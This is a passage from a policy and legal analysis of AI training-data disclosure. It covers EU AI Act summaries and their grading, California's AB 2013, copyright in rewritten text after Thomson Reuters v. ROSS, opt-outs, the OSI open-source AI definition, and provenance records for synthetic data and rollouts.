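The best grades went mainly to smaller developers of open models. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Only one summary received an A+ for both. It covers Baguettotron and Monad, two small models that Pleias trained only on its synthetic corpus, SYNTH. A developer can therefore document synthetic data well, although this is much easier with one public corpus than with the hundreds of sources behind a large commercial model.

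Microsoft's Phi-4 received the lowest grades, a D and an F. Yet Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 gives the exact proportions of its training data, which is more than OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed about its own models in these filings. The grades measure how well a company completed the EU summary, so they can be a poor guide to how much the public knows about a model.

In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the form calls for them. Mistral had not named its crawler, so website owners could not block it by name. The researchers also objected to vague phrases, such as Anthropic's statement that "some data" runs up to a certain month. Many summaries were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

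The AI Accountability Lab's *Recommendations* include more questions with a fixed set of answers and a central website for all the summaries. These changes would make the summaries easier to compare and find, but none of the recommendations would add a question about rollouts, verifiers or environments.

### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly and demand changes. The fine for breaking the rule can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a provider used particular works. Copyright and data protection law determine whether the provider collected its data lawfully.

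The AI Office gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

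*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act a más de 30* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than thirty companies received letters. It says the copyright requests went especially to providers that had not published summaries or had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office. If so, the AI Office began with missing summaries and left vague ones for later. A request for information is an early step and does not mean that the AI Office has found a breach.

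### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. It covers systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. The summary must state the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the datasets, how they cleaned them, and when they collected the data. The law sets no penalty of its own.

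California lets developers give the number of data points in broad ranges but requires an estimate for dynamic datasets, which the EU lets providers leave out. If rollouts count as a dataset, a developer should therefore include them in its California estimate. California's law doesn't define a data point, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens might count as one point or as 10,000.

AB 2013 also requires developers to disclose whether they used, or continue to use, synthetic data generation. The law defines this as a process in which "seed data are used to create artificial data" that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Developers can choose whether to explain why they needed the synthetic data.

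Rephrasing fits this definition well, because the original page is the seed and the rewrite resembles it. A rollout fits less well, because its only seed is a task of perhaps 200 tokens, and 10,000 tokens of trial and error have little statistical resemblance to that task. Absolute Zero, the method in which a model sets its own tasks, can start with almost no seed data. However, unlike the EU form, this definition doesn't require the data to come from "another" model, so developers have one less reason to exclude rollouts.

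Such distinctions have made little difference in practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers responded to AB 2013 with short statements about broad categories of data. A developer that answers "yes" to the question on synthetic data may have rephrased a few thousand pages or generated trillions of tokens.

### The trade-secret argument

xAI, the developer of Grok, challenged the law in federal court at the end of December 2025, in a case called *xAI v. Bonta*. (Rob Bonta is California's attorney general.) The company argued that its choice of datasets, their size and its methods of cleaning them are trade secrets. Forcing it to publish them would therefore take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague.

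In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He found that xAI had described the secrets it claimed too generally to show that the law would force it to reveal any. He assessed xAI's chances of success but made no final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

The underlying argument has some merit. Developers spend a lot of money finding out which data improves a model, and a competitor with a detailed recipe could skip those experiments. Disclosure would be especially revealing for reinforcement learning, because a list of purchased environments would show which skills a company planned to improve.

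But neither law requires a full account of how the training data was put together. The European Commission doesn't ask for the proportions of the mixture or the titles of individual works, and it asks for less detail about private data than about public data. A provider only has to say whether it has licensed datasets and what kind of content they contain. For websites outside the top 10%, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a particular domain. This would answer an individual publisher's question without giving competitors the whole list.

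xAI has since published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. According to Maynard, it reports using all six main kinds of source on the form and puts the model in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. The summary doesn't prove that every disclosure California might require would be harmless, but it does show that xAI can describe its data in general terms when a regulator requires it.

Some competitors have voluntarily published figures about reinforcement learning. Alibaba gave the exact number of its software tasks, and the developers of KAT-Coder-V2.5 and GLM-5 gave approximate numbers of environments. These companies withheld many details and may have chosen the most flattering figures to publish. Still, it is hard to argue that the approximate number of tasks, or the share that models wrote, must remain secret when rivals already publish such numbers.

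## When training material counts as publicly sourced

"Publicly sourced" has no settled definition. It can mean that anyone can read the material, that anyone can download it as a dataset, that its licence allows the use, that someone made it from public material, or that outsiders could rebuild it. A Wikipedia article meets all five conditions, but much of what reasoning models train on meets only one or two.

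### How the five meanings work

The loosest common meaning of "publicly sourced" is that anyone can read the material. In its policy on personal data in training, Anthropic describes the pages its crawler collects as "freely available to anyone browsing the internet". OpenAI defines publicly available information similarly.

OpenAI doesn't apply its definition consistently. Its help page lists three sources: public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. In a later passage on privacy law, OpenAI writes, "The information used to train our models is publicly available." That can't be true of customers' chats. The page mainly concerns web data, so OpenAI probably meant only that data, but anyone who quoted the sentence alone would misdescribe the training data.

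*Downloadable* is narrower than *public*. Anyone can read a forum's threads, but collecting all of them takes a crawler and a lot of time unless a packaged copy is available to download. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which Open Future quotes, lists "publicly available datasets that are readily downloadable" separately from data that crawlers obtained. The EU form for training summaries makes the same distinction.

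*Licensed* means that the rights holder permits the use. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) warns that "publicly available" does not mean "authorized". Its example is the Pile, an open dataset that included both Wikipedia, whose text often comes with a licence that allows reuse, and Books3, which held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

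*Derived* means that a person or a model made the material from something public, however many steps back. Neither the EU form nor California's AB 2013 uses this meaning. California's definition of synthetic data comes closest, because it connects artificial data to the "seed data" it was made from, but it covers only one step. Developers generally don't use this meaning either. In the statements Open Future quotes, Google and Mistral both list synthetic data separately from public information.

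*Rebuildable* comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. Its definition of open-source AI requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". OSI applies this test to a whole system. A single item passes the equivalent test if an outsider could make something that would serve the same purpose in training.

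### Eight kinds of material

The table applies these meanings to eight kinds of training material. It assumes that the developer keeps private whatever it makes or buys.

| Material | Readable | Downloadable | Licensed to the developer | Derived from public material | What an outsider would need to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum problem | Yes | Only if someone has packaged the forum | Depends on the forum's terms | Yes | The address of the thread |
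| A public repository inside a private environment | Code yes, task no | Code yes, task no | Usually, for the code | Mostly | The version of the code, the request and the tests |
| A rephrased web page | Original yes, rewrite no | No | Seldom | Yes, in one step | The page, the model and the prompt |
| An earlier model's solution | No | No | Depends on that model's terms | Through that model's training | The task and access to the same model |
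| The model's own rollout | No | No | No outside author to ask | Through the model's training | The tasks, verifier, code and starting model |
| A doctor's commissioned task | No | No | Yes, under the contract | Barely | Another doctor |
| A self-invented task | No | No | No outside author to ask | Through the model's training | The starting model and the code |
| A customer's session | No | No | Only for what the customer can license | Partly | The customer's cooperation |

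How public the repository environment appears depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the code has 2 million characters, and the company's request, tests and checking script add 6,000. By length, 99.7% of the environment is public, but the private 0.3% determines what the model has to do and which attempts earn a reward. It would therefore be accurate to describe the environment as built from public code, but not as a public task.

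Permission and public access also don't always go together. The doctor's task has the clearest licence of the eight, because the doctor agreed to write it for this purpose, but nobody outside the company and its supplier can read it. Books3 was publicly available, but it included copyrighted books without permission.

Anthropic may train on conversations that users choose to share and on those it flags for breaking its usage policy. A customer's session usually mixes several people's material. A customer who opts in can give permission for their own questions, but not for a colleague's report or a newspaper article they pasted into the chat.

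Tasks that a model invents for itself have no public source in the everyday sense, but they may be among the easiest training material to rebuild. Anyone with the starting model and the code can rerun a method such as Absolute Zero, and the new tasks would differ from the old ones but serve the same purpose. A problem taken from a forum, by contrast, is lost if the forum closes and nobody has kept a copy.

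Rewritten pages and rollouts both count as derived, but only a rewritten page has a particular source page, and anyone who has both texts can compare them line by line. A rollout is a model's response to a task, and the developer can't normally trace its sentences to specific text among the trillions of tokens the model was trained on.

### Whether generated material is public in origin

Some people would still call a rollout public in origin because the model that generated it was trained on public text. The argument has some force, since much of the ability that RLVR draws out of a model seems to come from its pre-training corpus. Open Future adds that the major developers probably all pre-train on nearly the same corpus, which is whatever public material they can get.

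Taken strictly, the argument makes the category of publicly sourced material either too broad or too narrow. If one public ancestor is enough, almost everything qualifies, including the doctor's task, since the doctor studied from published textbooks. Requiring every ancestor to be public would exclude almost everything from a commercial model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also train on private or licensed material.

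A compromise would be to estimate the public share. Suppose each new model trains on 60% public human text, 30% text from the previous model and 10% private human material. Suppose also that generated text has the same mixture of origins as the model that wrote it. The public share aₙ then changes from one model to the next according to

aₙ₊₁ = 0.6 + 0.3aₙ

If the first model learned only from public text, the public share falls to 90% for the second, 87% for the third and 86.1% for the fourth, and levels off at about 85.7%. The private share settles at about 14.3%, although no developer added more than 10% private material. The calculation gives every token equal weight, but a few million tokens of expert tasks could affect a model's medical answers more than a trillion tokens of shopping pages.

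Each part of the opposing argument, that generated material is new, private, and checked by something outside the public text, proves less than it seems to. A 10,000-token rollout is almost certainly a new text, but it can still contain copied passages. Privacy concerns who can read a text, so if a developer published its rollouts, they would no longer be private but their origin would be the same.

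The outside check is the strongest reason not to count this material as publicly sourced. The correct output of a Python program that reverses a list doesn't depend on what anyone wrote on the web. The check is less independent when the verifier compares an answer with one from a forum, and less still when the verifier is another language model. The verifier also only selects among attempts that the model wrote. Its scores add information that the corpus lacks, but the attempts still depend on the corpus.

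The two sides can agree on all of this and still disagree about the label, because one uses it to describe where the ability came from and the other to describe where the text came from. The second use is closer to what readers will expect of a label on training data. They would expect to find the contents of a publicly sourced dataset somewhere public, and they can't find rollouts that way.

The argument that model-generated data descends from public text works better as a reason to fund public sources of information. Open Future suggests that if all major models depend on the same public corpus, regulators should look beyond individual copyright disputes and make sure that some of the value goes to sustaining those sources. This proposal only requires that models depend on public text in general, so nobody has to trace a rollout back to a web page.

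### Copyright in rewritten text

The closest US ruling concerns text that people rewrote. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memos were similar in form to the graded tasks that AI companies now buy.

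LegalEase told its writers not to copy and paste, but they drew many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which summarize points of law in an opinion. Bibas (2025), the trial judge in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.*, therefore had to decide when a reworded sentence still counts as a copy.

The real headnotes are under seal, so Bibas made up an example. His headnote defines originality in copyright as independent creation with some minimal creativity. The memo asks whether originality means this, in nearly the same words. The court opinion makes the same point in a longer, differently worded sentence. Because the question's wording is closer to the headnote than to the opinion, the writer probably worked from the headnote.

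Bibas reviewed 2,830 headnotes in this way and found that for 2,243 of them (79%), the copying was too obvious for a reasonable jury to doubt. He left the rest for trial. The less original expression a source contains, the closer the later text must be to infringe.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls the appeals ruling the first of its kind by a US appeals court. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

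ROSS had argued fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, a commentary on the opinion, explains how the court dealt with each:

- ROSS's users never saw the headnotes, but ROSS used them to help people find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. The court called this "minimally transformative, at best".
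- The headnotes were published and mostly factual, which slightly favoured ROSS.
- ROSS said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That matches the 21,787 headnotes Thomson Reuters originally listed, not the 2,243 in the ruling.) The court replied that ROSS needed none of them, since it could have written questions from ten million free opinions.
- ROSS meant to replace Westlaw, so the effect on the market counted against it.

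The ruling means that rewriting a web page before training a model on it is not a defence in itself. Turning a page into questions and answers can be very similar to what LegalEase's writers did. But copyright doesn't protect facts, so a rewrite of the intercooler advertisement that keeps the cooling figures and changes every sentence is much safer than one that turns each sentence into a question. Because purpose also matters, a company that rephrased a textbook to train a competing tutor would be closer to ROSS than one that rephrased millions of assorted pages to teach a model general English.

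This analysis is harder to apply to rollouts. A rights holder would have to show that a particular rollout resembles a particular work. Bibas could compare memos with headnotes only because both still existed, whereas training software usually discards rollouts after a few updates.

On appeal, ROSS didn't dispute that it was responsible for its contractors' copying, so the court didn't have to decide whether a buyer is liable for what a supplier copies. A developer that buys environments can't safely assume that it won't be liable for its supplier's copying.

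The ruling has clear limits. ROSS's system generated no text, and its source was a subscription service, not the open web. The decision binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

Interested groups disagree about the *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* ruling. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court harmed fair use and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger could matter a lot for RLVR, because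 there are few ways to word a short mathematical problem, such as finding the remainder when 7 to the power of 100 is divided by 13. A long word problem with characters and a story contains much more that copyright can protect.

Other authorities have been friendlier to AI developers. The Copyright Office believes that training a general model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). Being transformative favours a finding of fair use but doesn't guarantee one, and Baker Botts' *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI* notes that the agency wants courts to decide case by case. Two California judges accepted AI companies' fair-use defences in June 2025, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts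 Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

None of these authorities has decided how copyright applies to a chain of models. In its account of how developers gather data, the Copyright Office mentions synthetic data only in a footnote, as a way to rely less on human works but at the risk of model collapse. A court could treat rewriting a text and training on the result as one use or two. It might also have to decide whether unlawful copying for a teacher model affects a student model that was not trained on the original works. The student's developer would have a good argument that general skills are not protected expression, but that argument would be weaker if the teacher's answers reproduced long passages.

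### What an opt-out reaches

Websites usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Anthropic says its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows this file and avoids password-protected pages. But robots.txt applies to crawler visits, and a model can be trained on a rewritten version of a page without a crawler visiting the page again.

Suppose a cooking site allows all crawlers in 2023, and Common Crawl copies a recipe from it. In 2024 a company rephrases the recipe and publishes the rewrite in a dataset. The site blocks AI crawlers in 2025. In 2026 another developer downloads the dataset and trains a model on the rewrite. The model learns from the recipe even though the developer's crawler has obeyed the block. NVIDIA's rephrased collections draw on Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2013, so cases like this are likely to be common.

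Anthropic's promise about robots.txt covers its own crawler. The company also trains on datasets that others have collected and made openly available, on users' conversations and on data it generates internally. It may reuse training material for later models. Its policy doesn't specify what happens to a rewritten version of a web page when the page's owner later opts out.

Developers can also apply opt-outs to older copies of web pages. For Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative removed pages from old crawls if their sites had since blocked AI crawlers. To do the same for rewrites, developers would need a record of which page each rewrite came from.

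In the European Union, the 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has reserved that use. A reservation clearly affects whether a company may copy a web page into a crawl or give it to a model to rewrite. The directive has no specific rule for a second company that receives only the rewrite. If the rewrite copies protected expression, ordinary copyright still applies to it, with or without a reservation. If it keeps only the facts, the site's owner may have no copyright claim over it.

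Privacy rights may extend further than copyright opt-outs. EU law protects information about an identifiable person, whatever its wording. If a rewritten text keeps someone's name and medical history, it is still that person's data. Anthropic lists internally generated data as a possible source of personal data, so requests to delete personal data or object to its use should cover generated text too. But these rights have exceptions, and people would have to know that the text exists to exercise them.

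### Open-source AI and reinforcement learning

OSI published its definition in October 2024, a month after OpenAI introduced o1. It requires developers to release the model's parameters and the complete code for training it, and to describe all the training data. They don't have to release all the data. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, distinguishes four classes:

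- People may copy, modify and reshare *open* data, and the developer must share it.
- People can inspect *public* data for as long as it stays online. The developer must say where to find it.
- People can get *obtainable* data from someone else, perhaps for a fee. The developer must say where.
- The developer can't share *unshareable* data for a reason it can explain, such as medical privacy. It must describe the data in detail.

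OSI argues that requiring developers to release all training data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche and rule out fields such as medicine. Critics reply that without the data nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomed the definition but called its data-sharing requirements contentious.

The definition doesn't mention rollouts or verifiers. The table shows how its requirements would probably apply.

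| Material | Closest requirement | What the developer would have to release |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from an open collection | Open data | The tasks |
| An environment that anyone can buy | Obtainable data | The seller's name |
| An environment bought for exclusive use | Unclear | A detailed description, if a contract is a good enough reason to withhold it |
| A verifier that is an ordinary program | Training code | The program |
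| A judge model | Unclear | At least its name and instructions |
| Rollouts | Training code and data description | The code that generates them, and an account of how the developer selected them |

In some ways this would be stricter than the EU form, which lets a developer leave out the verifier. The judge model is the biggest gap. If the judge is a commercial model that its owner later withdraws, an outsider couldn't repeat the scoring even with the complete training code.

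Some open projects have more reinforcement learning material to disclose than others. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released OLMo 3 with its pre-training corpus, its reinforcement learning tasks, and the code that trains the model and scores its answers. NVIDIA released many of the datasets for Nemotron 3 and a software library of training environments and their graders, but it shares only data it has the right to redistribute. The first version of Apertus was trained on example answers and preferences, without an RLVR stage, so there were no RLVR tasks or rollouts to release. Its EU summary earned high marks, but it is therefore not an example of how an open project should document reinforcement learning.

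An outsider can use OLMo 3's tasks and verifiers to generate the same kind of rollouts, but not the exact ones the model was trained on. OSI accepts this because it requires only an equivalent system. The original rollouts would still help someone find out why a model acquired a particular behavior. A sample from each stage of training would be much easier to publish than millions of complete texts.

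Outsiders can't always use published material. Prime Intellect, for example, found that many public software tasks failed its checks. An open project has to keep old software running so that people can still rebuild its environments.

OSI's volunteers tested existing models against the definition in 2024. Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 and an earlier version of OLMo passed, but Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. OSI stresses that these results are not certifications. All the models predate the spread of RLVR.

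### Records that follow text between models

Blankvoort and colleagues, who grade the EU summaries, suggest that each summary state whether the model is new or a modified version of another. A modified model's summary would link to the original model's summary or explain why there is none. They also want links between successive versions of a summary, so readers can see what has changed.

This would be easy and useful, but it would trace only a model's parameters, and much of the model's training data may have come from somewhere else. For example, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model started with a Qwen model's parameters, so the link would lead to Alibaba, but the solutions it was trained to imitate came from a version of R1. A fuller record would trace both the parameters and the text, but it would still miss the OpenAI answers in the training data of R1's base model, because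 they came from unlabelled web pages.

A more practical record would cover one step at a time. Each generated text could have a short entry listing its source page or task, the exact model version that wrote it, the prompt, the check it passed, and any licence. Readers could trace the text further back by looking up the records for the source and the model.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. At 200 bytes per entry, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would need about one gigabyte. If the documents in NVIDIA's 2.1 trillion tokens of rephrased text averaged about 700 tokens each, there would be roughly 3 billion of them. Their entries would take up about 600 gigabytes, or 7% of the size of the text.

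Getting companies to share accurate records is harder. Records of customers' sessions could reveal private information, and a list of prompts and environments could help competitors. Suppliers can also lie, as the Chinese contractors did when they sold students' work as the work of experts. An auditor could check a sample of the records by running the verifier on saved rollouts, or by comparing rewrites with the pages they supposedly came from.

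The records wouldn't have to be public to be useful. The European Commission already recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular website. If a developer recorded the source page for each rewrite, it could include rephrased copies in its answer and remove them if the owner opted out. It could not do this for a model's explanation that a student had posted on a blog without naming the source.
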